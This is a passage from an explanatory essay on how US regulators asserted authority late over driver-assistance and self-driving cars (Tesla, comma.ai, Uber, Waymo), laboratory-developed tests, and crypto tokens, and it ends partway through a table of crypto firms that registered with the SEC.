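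The agency lacked good data partly because nobody had to identify crashes involving driver-assistance systems, and carmakers' quarterly reports on some deaths and injuries did not include this information. In June 2021 NHTSA ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving systems at Level 2 and above. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Orders Crash Reporting for ADAS and Automated Driving System Equipped Vehicles* (2021) described the order as an exercise of the agency's existing authority. The Safety Act lets the agency demand reports from anyone "by general or special order", so it didn't have to go through the slow process of making a rule. Wansley's account of why agencies put off rules would predict a choice like this.

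Two months later NHTSA opened a second Autopilot investigation, citing eleven crashes since 2018 at scenes where police or other emergency crews were at work. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis in June 2022. Investigators reviewed 956 crashes, as NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) recounts. They set aside 489, because the data were too thin, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was off or the crash was otherwise unrelated. The remaining 467 fell into three groups:

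- In 211, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least to hit less hard.
- In 145, the car left a slippery road.
- In 111, the car left the road after the driver had switched off Autosteer by accident.

Foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal crashes. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot did so much of the driving that people trusted it, but its checks on their attention were weak. A comparison with other carmakers' systems supported this conclusion. The crash counts alone would not have supported it, because they don't show how often Teslas crashed per mile, with or without Autopilot.

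After several conversations with the agency, Tesla filed a recall on 12 December 2023 covering 2,031,220 cars. Electrek (2024) reported that Tesla disputed the findings but agreed to add warnings. The fix was a software update that, according to a notice quoted by Teslarati, made alerts more prominent, added checks when a driver switched Autosteer on, and suspended Autosteer for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. Because Tesla filed the recall itself, no court has had to decide whether weak driver monitoring is a defect.

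NHTSA soon doubted that the fix worked, and in April 2024, on the day it closed the investigation, it opened a new inquiry into the recall. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes after the update. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reported that in tests with the cabin camera covered, the agency could not find a difference in when the warnings began before and after the update.

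By January 2026 Tesla had installed the update on 2,007,492 cars, nearly 99 percent of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Few mechanical recalls reach so many owners, but the figure doesn't show whether the update affected crashes. The inquiry into whether the update made drivers pay more attention appears to still be open.

### Full Self-Driving

Tesla recalled about 363,000 cars in February 2023 because the test version of FSD could break traffic laws, such as by driving straight from a turn-only lane. On 7 October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into traffic violations, some again involving turn-only lanes, that covers an estimated 2,882,566 cars. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most involved running red lights or moving into oncoming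 lanes. Several happened at one intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action.

At Level 2 the driver is responsible for obeying traffic law, so Tesla could argue that the driver was responsible for all of these violations. NHTSA is asking whether FSD sometimes acts so unexpectedly that a driver has no real chance to intervene. If so, the driver can't supervise it properly, even if the owner's manual requires it. Carrier Management (2025) reported that Tesla released an FSD update the same week but did not comment on the investigation.

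The inquiry has moved slowly. NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions on 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). In January, Tesla asked for more time, saying it was answering two other large requests and still had 8,313 records to check by hand. NHTSA (2026) gave it until 23 February to provide some of the answers.

In October 2024, NHTSA opened a separate investigation into FSD's performance in sun glare, fog and dust. The agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026, when it had nine crashes and one death on file. NHTSA (2026) found additional crashes in Tesla's answers and noted that in these, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla had been updating how FSD recognises poor visibility, but the new version might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after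 additional crashes*. Neither investigation appears to have led to a recall by early December 2026.

NHTSA has kept the crash-reporting order but loosened it in April 2025. It gave firms five days, up from one, to report the most serious crashes, and stopped requiring reports of Level 2 crashes whose only notable result was that a vehicle needed towing. Some observers had expected the Trump administration to repeal the order, according to the law firm Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

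NHTSA justified the longer deadline in its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* by saying that staff often took several days to follow up on a report anyway. It estimated the yearly burden on industry at 19,208 hours, down from 31,319. The order runs for three years from April 2025, and in 2026 NHTSA sought clearance to keep collecting the reports for another three. Mondaq reported that the agency had earlier planned to make the order a permanent rule.

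Outsiders still can't see everything the agency sees, because firms may ask it to keep three items confidential: which version of the software the car had, whether the car was somewhere the system was designed to work, and the written account of the crash. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported on three further deaths in redacted federal records. Readers of such records may not be able to tell whether Autopilot or FSD was on. That June, a letter from Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of "dangerous gaps" in NHTSA's data, which made it hard to check Tesla's claims that FSD is far safer than a human driver.

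### comma.ai gives its product away

NHTSA treated a much smaller firm differently in 2016. George Hotz, a well-known hacker, had founded comma.ai to sell the comma one, a $999 device that would add Autopilot-like features to certain Hondas and Acuras. In January, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had sent him a cease-and-desist letter. According to Fortune (2016), Hotz replied that the state's rules did not apply because a driver had to monitor the system constantly. This was the Level 2 argument, which is a good one for a product that will always need a human driver.

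It did not work against NHTSA. On 27 October the agency wrote that it was concerned about the safety of customers and other road users, and "strongly encourage[d]" Hotz to delay the launch until he could ensure that the device was safe. The Truth About Cars' *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (2016) went through the attached special order, a demand for information addressed to one firm. The order asked 15 questions, on matters such as how owners would install the device, but did not ban it. Electrek reported that answers were due by 10 November, with penalties of up to $21,000 a day for not replying. On 28 October Hotz announced on Twitter that he was cancelling the product, and that he would rather build technology than deal with "regulators and lawyers".

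Hotz later called the agency's response reasonable but badly timed. He told autoevolution, in *George Hotz's Comma One Becomes Comma Neo, Is Available Online for Free*, that comma.ai was not even taking pre-orders when NHTSA asked him for a user manual under oath. Jalopnik's *The Feds Were Right To Question The Safety*, however, argued that a firm about to put people's lives at risk should be able to answer questions like these.

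Brad Templeton, a software entrepreneur who had advised Google's self-driving project, thought that such questions would have stopped Autopilot too if NHTSA had asked them before its launch. In Brad Ideas' *Comma.ai cancels comma-one add-on box after threats from NHTSA*, he also thought Tesla could have answered many that comma.ai could not, partly because less of its system depended on machine learning. Both points suggest that Tesla gained from moving early. A death in a Tesla had made regulators more assertive, but the first firm affected was comma.ai, which had not sold anything. Tesla kept selling Autopilot while NHTSA investigated.

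On 30 November comma.ai published its code, called openpilot, and plans for a device to run it. Hotz was open about wanting to avoid regulation. According to Nextgov's *To Dodge Regulators, Self-Driving Car Startup Released All Its Code for Free* (2016), he believed NHTSA's authority covered only physical products. Webber's *American start-up Comma.ai releases open-source autonomous driving kit* (2016) reports that he also argued that publishing plans was closer to free speech than to selling a product.

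The first argument looks weak, since NHTSA had declared two months earlier that software was vehicle equipment. The second is stronger, because a recall needs a manufacturer to carry it out, and someone who builds a device at home from free plans isn't obviously a manufacturer. No court seems to have ruled on either argument. In later years comma.ai stayed in business by selling devices on which buyers installed openpilot themselves.

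### Uber leaves California

Uber, the ride-hailing company, also used the Level 2 argument, though it suited Uber's cars much less well. On 14 December 2016 Uber began carrying passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvos, each with an employee behind the wheel. California had required a permit for such tests since 2014. The application cost $150, and 20 companies had a permit. Uber refused to apply because the state defined an autonomous vehicle as one that could drive without a person controlling or monitoring it, and Uber's cars needed monitoring. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, compared them to Teslas on Autopilot.

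Tesla, however, was selling a system that its customers would always have to supervise, while Uber's employees were supervising software that Uber meant to run without them. If having a human monitor exempted a car from the rules, hardly any test would need a permit. NHTSA's crash-reporting order now explicitly counts a prototype as an automated driving system if its developer intends it to become one, even with a safety operator on board.

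California told Uber to stop on the first day and a week later cancelled the registrations of its 16 cars. The permit rule was already two years old and nobody had been hurt, so the state was not claiming authority retroactively. Uber trucked the cars to Arizona, where Governor Doug Ducey had welcomed the company and it needed no special permit. In March 2017 Uber applied for and received the California permit, but it kept much of its testing in Arizona.

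On the night of 18 March 2018, one of the Volvos struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. Accident investigators at the NTSB found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and with each change it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict her path. Its design did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

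Uber had turned off Volvo's emergency braking during tests, and its own software delayed hard braking by a second to avoid reacting to false alarms. The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. Uber had recently cut the crew from two people to one.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and also faulted Uber's safety management and Arizona's weak oversight. Ducey had suspended Uber's tests within days of the crash. Uber settled with Herzberg's family, closed its Arizona operation and in December 2020 agreed to hand its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora. Prosecutors did not charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation.

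### What Waymo did differently

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, got permits as they became available. It was among the first firms to receive a California testing permit in 2014, and in 2018 it became the first to get one for cars with nobody at the wheel. In August 2023 the state cleared it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

It's hard to attribute Waymo's success over Uber simply to its cooperation with regulators. Google had been testing on California's roads since 2009, before the state had any rules for it, and then lobbied for the law that created them. Waymo also took advantage of Arizona's looser rules, opening a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, nearly three years before it had the same freedom in San Francisco.

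The firms also differed in experience. Uber had started its programme only in 2015, and in early 2018 its cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between operator interventions, according to documents obtained by *The New York Times*. Waymo reported an average of about 5,600 miles in California in 2017. The two companies counted interventions differently, but that can't account for such a large gap. Waymo also had a rich parent company that could wait years for revenue.

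A California permit would not have fixed Uber's software, and Uber held one on the night Herzberg died. The state required trained test drivers, insurance, and reports of crashes and interventions, but it did not examine how well the cars drove. If Uber had done all its testing in California, though, it would have had to send the state its intervention figures, and someone might have asked why they were so poor. Having a permit didn't prevent trouble at Cruise, which lost its permit in 2023 after giving regulators an incomplete account of a crash. Waymo's permits did not free it from NHTSA's oversight, and in December 2025 it announced a recall of its software because its cars had driven past stopped school buses.

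Asking federal regulators early also had limits. In 2015 Google asked NHTSA how the safety standards applied to a car without a steering wheel or pedals. The agency replied in February 2016 that it would treat the software as the driver but couldn't confirm compliance with some standards until it changed them. Waymo retired the design in 2017 and moved to minivans with ordinary controls.

Tesla instead decided for itself that its Cybercab, which also has no steering wheel or pedals, met every applicable standard. It began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026, and NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency will examine how far Tesla relied on its own judgment that some standards did not apply.

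## Why did the FDA's claim over laboratory-developed tests fail?

The FDA's claim failed because a federal judge ruled in March 2025 that a test that a laboratory designs and runs itself is a service, while the agency's statute covers devices. The FDA had asserted authority over these tests since the 1990s but had rarely used it. Unlike the FAA and NHTSA, which ended up with most of the power they claimed, the FDA lost in the first court to rule on its new regulation and did not appeal.

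### Tests that never leave the laboratory

A hospital that wants to test a tumour for a mutation can buy a kit of chemicals and instructions from a manufacturer. Unless the kit is low-risk, the manufacturer usually needs FDA review before selling it. Alternatively, a laboratory can design its own procedure, called a laboratory-developed test, and run it on the samples it receives. Examples include genomic testing for cancer and most newborn screening, according to the Congressional Research Service. Although only samples and results travel, one laboratory can serve the whole country by post.

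Another agency, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), already inspected the laboratories. It enforces the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA), which Congress passed in 1988 after newspapers reported that overworked laboratories were misreading cervical smears. CMS inspectors look at staff, records and quality control.

Under CLIA, a laboratory must show that its test measures accurately, which is called analytical validity. The FDA also asks for clinical validity, meaning evidence that the measurement reliably indicates the patient's condition. For example, a laboratory could measure a protein accurately but be wrong that it predicts cancer.

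### Thirty years of unused authority

Congress gave the FDA power over medical devices in 1976. The FDA's 2024 final rule, *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests*, explains that the agency generally left laboratories' own tests alone because they were mostly simple, low-volume tests for local patients. It adds that this enforcement discretion "developed as a matter of practice", meaning that nobody announced it at the time.

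The FDA first put its claim over laboratory-developed tests in writing in a 1992 draft. In a 1997 rule on the chemical ingredients that laboratories buy, it stated that laboratories making their own tests were device manufacturers, but that it would generally not enforce the device rules against them. Laboratories relied on this lack of enforcement while disputing that they were device manufacturers.

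Over the next two decades, laboratories built national businesses on some of these tests. In 2014 the FDA published draft guidance that would have phased in its requirements over nine years, starting with the riskiest tests. Laboratories and many members of Congress objected, and the agency shelved the draft in November 2016, ten days after the presidential election. A bill that would have given the FDA explicit authority over the tests failed in Congress in December 2022.

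The FDA then proposed a binding rule in October 2023, received more than 6,500 comments and published the final version on 6 May 2024. The rule added ten words, "including when the manufacturer of these products is a laboratory", to the regulation's statement that diagnostic products are devices. The accompanying policy ended enforcement discretion in five stages over four years, starting with requirements to report harm and finishing with review before sale. The FDA estimated that the rule would cost about $1.3 billion a year and bring benefits of about $3.5 billion a year, with wide ranges around both figures.

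### Theranos

The best-known scandal involving such tests was that of Theranos, a Californian company that Elizabeth Holmes founded in 2003. It promised to run hundreds of tests on a few drops of blood from a fingertip. In 2013 it began taking samples in Walgreens pharmacies. It treated its tests as laboratory-developed, which let it sell them without FDA review. Its own machine, the Edison, handled only a small fraction of them, and staff ran most of the others on conventional analysers, some of which they had altered to take tiny samples.

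*The Wall Street Journal* exposed Theranos in October 2015, and CMS was mainly responsible for shutting down its testing. In January 2016 CMS warned that problems at the company's main laboratory put patients in immediate jeopardy. Theranos voided two years of results from its Edison devices. In July CMS announced that it would revoke the laboratory's certificate and bar Holmes from owning or operating a laboratory for two years, and by the autumn Theranos was closing its laboratories. Federal prosecutors charged Holmes with fraud in 2018. In 2022 a jury convicted her of defrauding investors but acquitted her on the charges concerning patients.

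FDA review before sale would probably have stopped the Edison tests. Theranos would have had to submit accuracy data for each one, and by the time it was exposed it had clearance for only one test, for herpes. But a company that deceived its investors might have deceived reviewers too. The FDA also had undisputed authority over the small tube in which Theranos collected blood. After FDA inspectors found in 2015 that the tube was an uncleared device, the company stopped using it for everything except the herpes test. The agency could have acted two years earlier.

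The FDA published its draft guidance a year before Theranos was exposed, so the scandal did not prompt the agency's claim. After the scandal, the FDA had a notorious case, a text ready to finalise and a stated wish to act, but it still gave up. This fits Wansley's argument that delay lets an industry acquire political protection, and it counts against any theory that a big enough scandal reliably produces regulation.

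### How bad were the tests?

The FDA's strongest evidence in 2024 was a study by Pfeifer and colleagues that directly compared laboratory-developed tests with an FDA-approved test. They sent the same samples, made to imitate tumour tissue, to 19 laboratories, which tested them for mutations used to choose a cancer drug. The FDA-approved test made no errors, while seven laboratories reported every mutation correctly, three made fewer than five errors, and nine made five or more.

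Laboratories called the study flawed and pointed to a reanalysis by Zehir and colleagues, who described the laboratories' performance as excellent. The FDA replied that even in the reanalysis, only eight of the 19 laboratories got everything right and four made more than five errors. The two sides disagreed partly because most individual results can be correct even when a few laboratories do badly, but a patient normally gets one test from one laboratory.

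New York, which runs its own approval programme, told the FDA that more than half of laboratories' original applications had design flaws, inadequate data or similar problems that prevented approval. This suggests that poor validation was common and that a regulator other than the FDA could catch it.

The rest of the evidence was weaker. The agency had compiled a list of worrying tests, with four concerns first identified between 2008 and 2011 and 23 between 2020 and 2023. But it had not confirmed the complaints on the list, and the number may have risen partly because the agency searched harder. When challenged, it conceded that one study it had cited did not show that laboratories' tests were worse than approved ones. It also stopped citing another study, which a possible competitor of the laboratories had funded.

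Laboratories also argued that their tests find things that approved tests miss. Benayed and colleagues used an unapproved test on patients with lung cancer and found complex mutations in 33 of them. Ten received a targeted drug, and the researchers counted eight as benefiting. The FDA counted only two because it excluded patients whose disease had stopped growing, and it then divided by all 33 patients rather than the ten who got the drug. Dividing by 33 seems unfair to the test, since patients who didn't get the drug couldn't benefit from it. The agency's better point was that approved tests could have identified both of the patients it counted.

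Nobody knew how often laboratory-developed tests harmed patients, partly because the FDA had not required laboratories to report problems. Reports from makers of test kits had revealed that high doses of biotin, a common supplement, were distorting some blood tests, and the makers redesigned their kits. But the FDA had no list of the laboratory-developed tests that might have the same fault, so some laboratories may still be giving out wrong results because of it. NHTSA lacked similar data on crashes until it ordered carmakers to report them. The FDA tried to require reporting through the same rule that imposed review before sale, and it lost both requirements when a court struck down the rule.

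### Early 2020

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the FDA required laboratories to get authorisation for their tests, and many people blamed the agency for the shortage that followed. Its enforcement discretion did not extend to declared emergencies. Once the health secretary declared one for COVID-19 testing on 4 February 2020, a hospital laboratory needed FDA authorisation for a new virus test that it could normally have introduced without it.

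The federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had the first authorised test, and within days state laboratories found that many of its kits did not work properly. University laboratories had their own tests but could not use them on patients without FDA authorisation. On 24 February the association of public health laboratories asked the FDA for enforcement discretion. On 29 February the FDA let qualified laboratories begin testing while they prepared their applications. The virus had been spreading in the United States for most of February with very little testing.

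The FDA denies that it unnecessarily delayed sound tests. It says it offered an application template in January, had talked to 100 test makers by the end of February, and authorised some tests within a day of getting complete data. It also found design or validation problems in 82 of the first 125 applications from laboratories. One academic medical centre explained the thin applications differently, saying it had deliberately sent minimal data to get quick feedback on what the agency wanted.

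Many of the early tests were poorly validated, and a wrong result could send an infectious person home. But the alternative for most patients in February was no test, and the test the government had authorised was faulty. The fairest criticism is probably that many laboratories, after decades without routine dealings with the FDA, had to learn its procedures in the middle of an emergency.

The episode also weakened the agency's legal position. In August 2020 its parent department announced that the FDA could not require review of laboratory-developed tests without first issuing a formal rule. The department reversed this policy in November 2021, under a new president, but it had already publicly questioned whether decades of informal statements were enough to require review.

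### A service, not a device

The American Clinical Laboratory Association, which represents laboratory companies, sued over the 2024 rule, as did the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a professional body. Judge Sean Jordan of the federal court for the Eastern District of Texas decided the cases together on 31 March 2025, five weeks before the first stage of the rule was due to begin.

His decision started with the statute, which defines a device through a list of physical things that begins "instrument, apparatus, implement, machine" and ends with any "similar or related article". Jordan held that a laboratory-developed test is instead a service in which trained professionals use equipment to produce information for a doctor. The FDA argued that the chemicals, instruments and procedure together form a test "system", and that a system is a device whoever puts it together. Jordan accepted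 that the equipment may consist of devices but not that using it creates another one, just as using a scalpel doesn't make an operation a device.

He also relied on CLIA. Congress passed this separate law in 1988 to address inaccurate laboratory testing, and put another agency in charge of it. It would have been odd for Congress to do this if the FDA already had much stronger powers over the same tests. The Supreme Court had ruled in June 2024 that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so the FDA's long-held view carried little weight.

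The FDA's argument had some merit. A kit and a laboratory's own test can use the same chemistry on the same machine to answer the same question about the same patient. Reviewing only one makes little sense on safety grounds, just as the FAA's distinction between paid and unpaid drone flights made little sense. But the FDA had to rely on a list of objects and faced a competing statute, whereas the FAA, when it charged Pirker, had a definition of "aircraft" broad enough to include a foam model and faced no competing statute on model aircraft.

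The FDA could have appealed but didn't. On 19 September 2025 it removed the ten words, as AABB's *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) reported. AABB, an association for blood banks and related therapies, had opposed the rule. FDA's *Medical Devices; Laboratory Developed Tests; Implementation of Vacatur* (2025) calls the removal "ministerial", meaning that the agency was only carrying out the court's order. By the agency's main estimates, the removal would lose the country $3.7 billion a year in benefits and save $1.4 billion in costs, although the ranges overlap enough that the rule might have been a net loss.

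No appeals court has ruled on whether the FDA has authority over laboratory-developed tests. The restored regulation doesn't mention laboratories, just as it didn't during the decades when laboratories disputed the FDA's claim to that authority.

### Who gained from waiting

Laboratories that never approached the FDA sold their tests for decades without the cost of review, and the court then confirmed that they had not needed the review.

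Laboratories already selling tests would have had an advantage over later entrants even if the rule had survived. The FDA feared that patients would lose tests they depended on, so it planned to exempt tests already on the market from review and from most of its quality requirements. A laboratory that launched a test in April 2024 could have kept selling it, while a competitor launching a similar test that June would eventually have had to submit it for review. Any firm that anticipated the exemption had a reason to launch quickly.

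Some firms sought FDA approval anyway, and the main reward was insurance coverage. Foundation Medicine had sold a genetic test for tumours as a laboratory-developed test since 2012. It submitted a new version, FoundationOne CDx, for joint review by the FDA and CMS. On 30 November 2017 the FDA approved the 324-gene test and CMS proposed that Medicare cover it nationwide. CMS finalised coverage for patients with advanced cancer in March 2018. Competitors without FDA approval had to persuade Medicare's regional contractors to cover their tests. A few months later the drug company Roche, already the majority owner, agreed to buy the rest of Foundation Medicine at a price that valued the company at $5.3 billion. It's hard to say how much of that valuation was due to the approval.

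Exact Sciences had taken the same route in 2014 with Cologuard, a stool test for colon cancer, and also won national coverage. Neither firm's coverage depended on whether the FDA could have required it to apply, so both kept their coverage after the agency lost in court.

Labs could also get paid without FDA approval, as Genomic Health did with Oncotype DX, a test that helps predict whether a breast cancer will return. The company began selling it in 2004, published clinical studies, and persuaded a Medicare contractor to cover it about two years later. Insurers wanted evidence that the test was useful, and FDA approval was one way of providing it.

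Seeking FDA clearance could also backfire. One laboratory told the agency that it had spent nine years and more than $1 million seeking clearance for a test that monitors leukaemia before giving up. The FDA replied that much of this time went on six voluntary consultations before the formal application, and that the laboratory had declined to do validation studies that were within its ability. The agency then included the application, with the name removed, in its list of tests that raised public health concerns, 26 of which it had reviewed through such submissions. Laboratories that showed the FDA their data thus gave it evidence for regulating every laboratory, which it could not get from those that stayed away.

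### After the ruling

The Association for Molecular Pathology (2026), which was on the winning side, has since asked for more regulation, but from CMS rather than the FDA. In a September 2026 letter to CMS, it argued that CLIA should be the only federal law governing these tests and that CMS should explicitly require laboratories to establish clinical validity. That requirement would fill much of the gap in standards that the FDA had complained about, but it would not by itself introduce outside review before sale.

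The U.S. House of Representatives' *Enhancing Clinical Laboratory Innovation and Access Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that Representative Neal Dunn of Florida introduced on 19 May, takes a similar approach. It would declare that laboratory-developed tests are not devices and, two years after enactment, require laboratories to have documented evidence of both kinds of validity. That evidence could range from a clinical study to something as weak as a case history. Laboratories could ask an approved third party to confirm that a test met the standard, but wouldn't have to.

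CMS may also act without Congress. In July 2026 it asked for comments on updating the CLIA regulations, whose technical standards have changed little since 1992. According to Epstein Becker Green's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026), the questions cover how laboratories validate their own tests and how they use AI to interpret results. CMS also asked about firms that analyse laboratory data without handling samples. CLIA generally doesn't cover these firms now, so their AI products may go unregulated, depending on how the FDA treats the software. The law firm expects any new rules to take one to three years.

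The FDA, meanwhile, has proposed moving tissue tests used to decide who gets a targeted cancer drug from full approval, which has a filing fee of $636,732, to a notification that costs $28,653 (Gayed, 2026, *The FDA Wants to Cut a $636,732 Toll on Cancer Tests*). One of the two dominant makers of these tests had asked for the change.

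## Did enforcement lead crypto firms to register or to leave?

The largest American crypto firms stayed in the country, refused to register and fought in court against the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stocks and bonds. A few other firms registered, and some left the country or shut out American customers. Unlike the FDA, which lost in court, the SEC won most of its cases, but it gave up much of its claim to jurisdiction over crypto after a change of president in 2025.

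### Why it mattered whether a token is a security

A crypto token is an entry on a blockchain, a public ledger copied across many computers. Some tokens serve as money, some pay for a service, and some give the holder a vote in a project or a share of its income. If a token is a security, a firm that sells it to the public must register the sale with the SEC and disclose its finances and risks, or qualify for an exemption. The token can then trade only through exchanges and brokers that are registered with the SEC.

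If the token is not a security, almost none of these duties apply. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) can still pursue fraud in the token's market, but it closely supervises only derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on the price of something else.

The statute's long list of securities includes the "investment contract", a term Congress left undefined. The Supreme Court defined it in 1946, in *SEC v. W.J. Howey Co.* Howey sold strips of a Florida orange grove, mostly to people from other states who knew nothing about growing oranges. Most buyers also signed a contract under which a sister company tended the trees, sold the fruit and paid them a share. The Court held that these land sales were investment contracts, because the buyers had put money into a common enterprise and expected profits from other people's efforts.

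The SEC first applied this test to tokens from The DAO (short for "decentralised autonomous organisation"), an investment fund that ran on computer code and had no directors. In the spring of 2016, investors bought its tokens with about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain. Anything of value, including ether, can count as an investment of money. The DAO pooled the ether to finance projects, which made the venture a common enterprise, and token holders expected to share in the projects' earnings.

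It was less obvious that the profits would come from other people's efforts, since holders could vote on which projects to fund. The SEC decided that these votes gave holders little control. Holders could vote only on proposals that the founders' chosen "Curators" had already approved, and thousands of people using pseudonyms could not easily act together. Bitcoin doesn't meet this part of the test, because its buyers don't depend on the work of any founder or company.

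### A report that punished nobody

On 17 June 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO's code and drained about a third of its ether. Most of the people running Ethereum then agreed to rewrite its ledger so that investors could get their money back.

According to Judge Ambro (2025), in *Coinbase, Inc. v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, the SEC's early crypto cases were typically frauds that happened to involve bitcoin, and the agency only turned to whether tokens themselves were securities in 2017. Its report on The DAO, published on 25 July that year, concluded that The DAO's tokens were securities, and so that a law from the 1930s had applied to their sale all along. The SEC (2017) brought no charges, but its announcement cautioned others that the law could cover token sales whatever technology they used, depending on the facts.

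This was a late claim in the strict sense, though a very gentle one. It's less clear that the theft triggered it. The report describes the theft but came out 13 months later, when start-ups were raising hundreds of millions of dollars a month through similar sales, called initial coin offerings. Registration would not have fixed the flaw in the code either, though it might have forced the founders to describe the risks. The SEC was probably responding to the boom in coin offerings at least as much as to the theft, much as the FAA acted before the Christmas rush of new drone owners.

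### Ripple and Coinbase

In 2020 the messaging company Telegram agreed to return $1.2 billion to investors and pay an $18.5 million penalty after a judge blocked it from issuing its token. That December the SEC sued Ripple, a payments company that had been selling a token called XRP since 2013.

In July 2023, Judge Analisa Torres held that Ripple had sold investment contracts when it sold about $729 million of XRP directly to hedge funds and other institutions. These buyers knew they were funding Ripple, and Ripple had told them that its work would make XRP more valuable. But she held that Ripple's sales of about $757 million on exchanges were not investment contracts, because those buyers couldn't tell whether their money was going to Ripple or to another seller.

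This reasoning follows the wording of *Howey* closely, but the result is odd. Congress wrote the securities laws mainly to protect people who know less than the seller, yet the ruling protected hedge funds and not the public. Later that month Jed Rakoff, another judge in the same court, rejected the distinction in a case against Terraform Labs, whose currency had collapsed in 2022. Torres fined Ripple $125 million in August 2024, although the SEC had asked for nearly $2 billion.

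In June 2023 the SEC sued Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, for operating as an exchange, broker and clearing agency without registering as any of them. The SEC had reviewed a long description of Coinbase's business before the company listed its shares on Nasdaq in 2021, and Coinbase argued that the agency could hardly call that business illegal now. The SEC replied that reviewing a company's disclosures doesn't mean approving what it does. The trial court let most of the case proceed and in January 2025 allowed Coinbase an early appeal, as Bressler's *Coinbase Inc. v. SEC* (2025) recounts.

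### Could a firm have registered?

Crypto firms accused the SEC of "regulation by enforcement", making policy through lawsuits instead of through rules that firms could read in advance. The SEC answered that the law was already clear and that firms only had to register.

In May 2021 Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC from 2021 to 2025, told Congress that crypto exchanges had no regulatory framework at either the SEC or the CFTC, and that only Congress could really address this. But that August he said there was "actually a lot of clarity", and in December 2022 he said the SEC had enough authority. Coinbase cited such statements as proof that the agency had changed its position. Ambro wasn't persuaded, because individual officials don't speak for the agency, and Coinbase had given its own investors the same warning in 2021.

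Coinbase's better argument was practical. In July 2022, 11 months before the SEC sued it, the company petitioned the agency for new rules and listed ways in which the old ones didn't fit:

- People use some tokens to pay fees on a blockchain, which they couldn't easily do if every transfer had to go through a broker.
- Some blockchains have no company behind them that could register a token or publish accounts.
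- Brokers must keep customers' securities in their "physical possession or control", and SEC staff generally didn't accept that holding the cryptographic keys to a token was enough.
- An exchange that registered could list only registered securities, although Coinbase considered most tokens commodities.

The SEC didn't reply to Coinbase's petition until December 2023, after the company had asked a federal appeals court to make it answer. The agency rejected the petition in one paragraph. It disagreed that the existing rules were unworkable, and said that it had other priorities and that work already under way might inform any later changes.

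On 13 January 2025, the appeals court called the first of these reasons "vacuous", because the SEC had stated its disagreement without explaining it, and ordered the agency to give a proper answer. But it refused to make the SEC write rules. Steptoe's *Crypto Wine and Ill-Fitting Regulatory Bottles* notes that one consideration was that only economic interests were at stake.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *3rd Circuit Rules for Coinbase* (2025) notes that the court agreed with the SEC on many substantive issues. The court held that an agency may develop policy case by case, and that a firm that lacked fair notice should raise that as a defence when the agency sues it. It also saw nothing unusual in a law that makes some new businesses difficult or even impossible to run.

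Judge Stephanos Bibas joined the decision but criticised the SEC more sharply in a separate opinion. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Third Circuit Demands Greater Clarity From SEC Regarding Digital Asset Regulation* (2025), he objected that Coinbase had screened tokens to avoid listing securities, and the SEC had then used the screening against it. He asked "why try at all" if the agency treats firms that try to comply this way. Laboratories could have asked the same after the FDA put voluntary applications on its list of worrying tests.

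### What happened to those that registered

*Lessons from Crypto Projects' Failed Attempts to Register with the SEC* (2023) describes what happened to the few firms that tried to register, as the SEC had said they could. Slaughter, Biber and Seira wrote it for Paradigm, a crypto investment firm that backed Coinbase in the petition case, so they had a stake in showing that registration was hopeless.

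Between 2018 and 2020, six start-ups that had sold tokens without registering settled with the SEC and agreed to repay investors and register their tokens. The SEC called the settlements a "path to compliance". By March 2023 five of the six had stopped operating in the United States or reporting to the agency, and none of the tokens had a meaningful market. One of the six, Gladius, had reported itself to the SEC, which waived any penalty in return. Gladius dissolved without registering its token, and reportedly without repaying anyone.

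These six are weak evidence about registration, because a start-up that has to refund its investors may well fail whatever else happens to it. Many token projects from 2017 also failed without ever dealing with the SEC. The more informative cases are firms that nobody forced, which used Regulation A, a lighter procedure for small public offerings:

| Firm | What approval took | What happened next |
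|---|---|---|
| Blockstack, later called Hiro | Over 10 months and a reported $2.8 million in fees | Its board decided in January 2021 that the token was no longer a security; the SEC's enforcement staff then opened an inquiry |
| YouNow | Over two years, reportedly | It gave up its token, Props, in August 2021 |
| Ceres | Over two years and 11 rounds of SEC comments | It had issued no tokens two years after approval |

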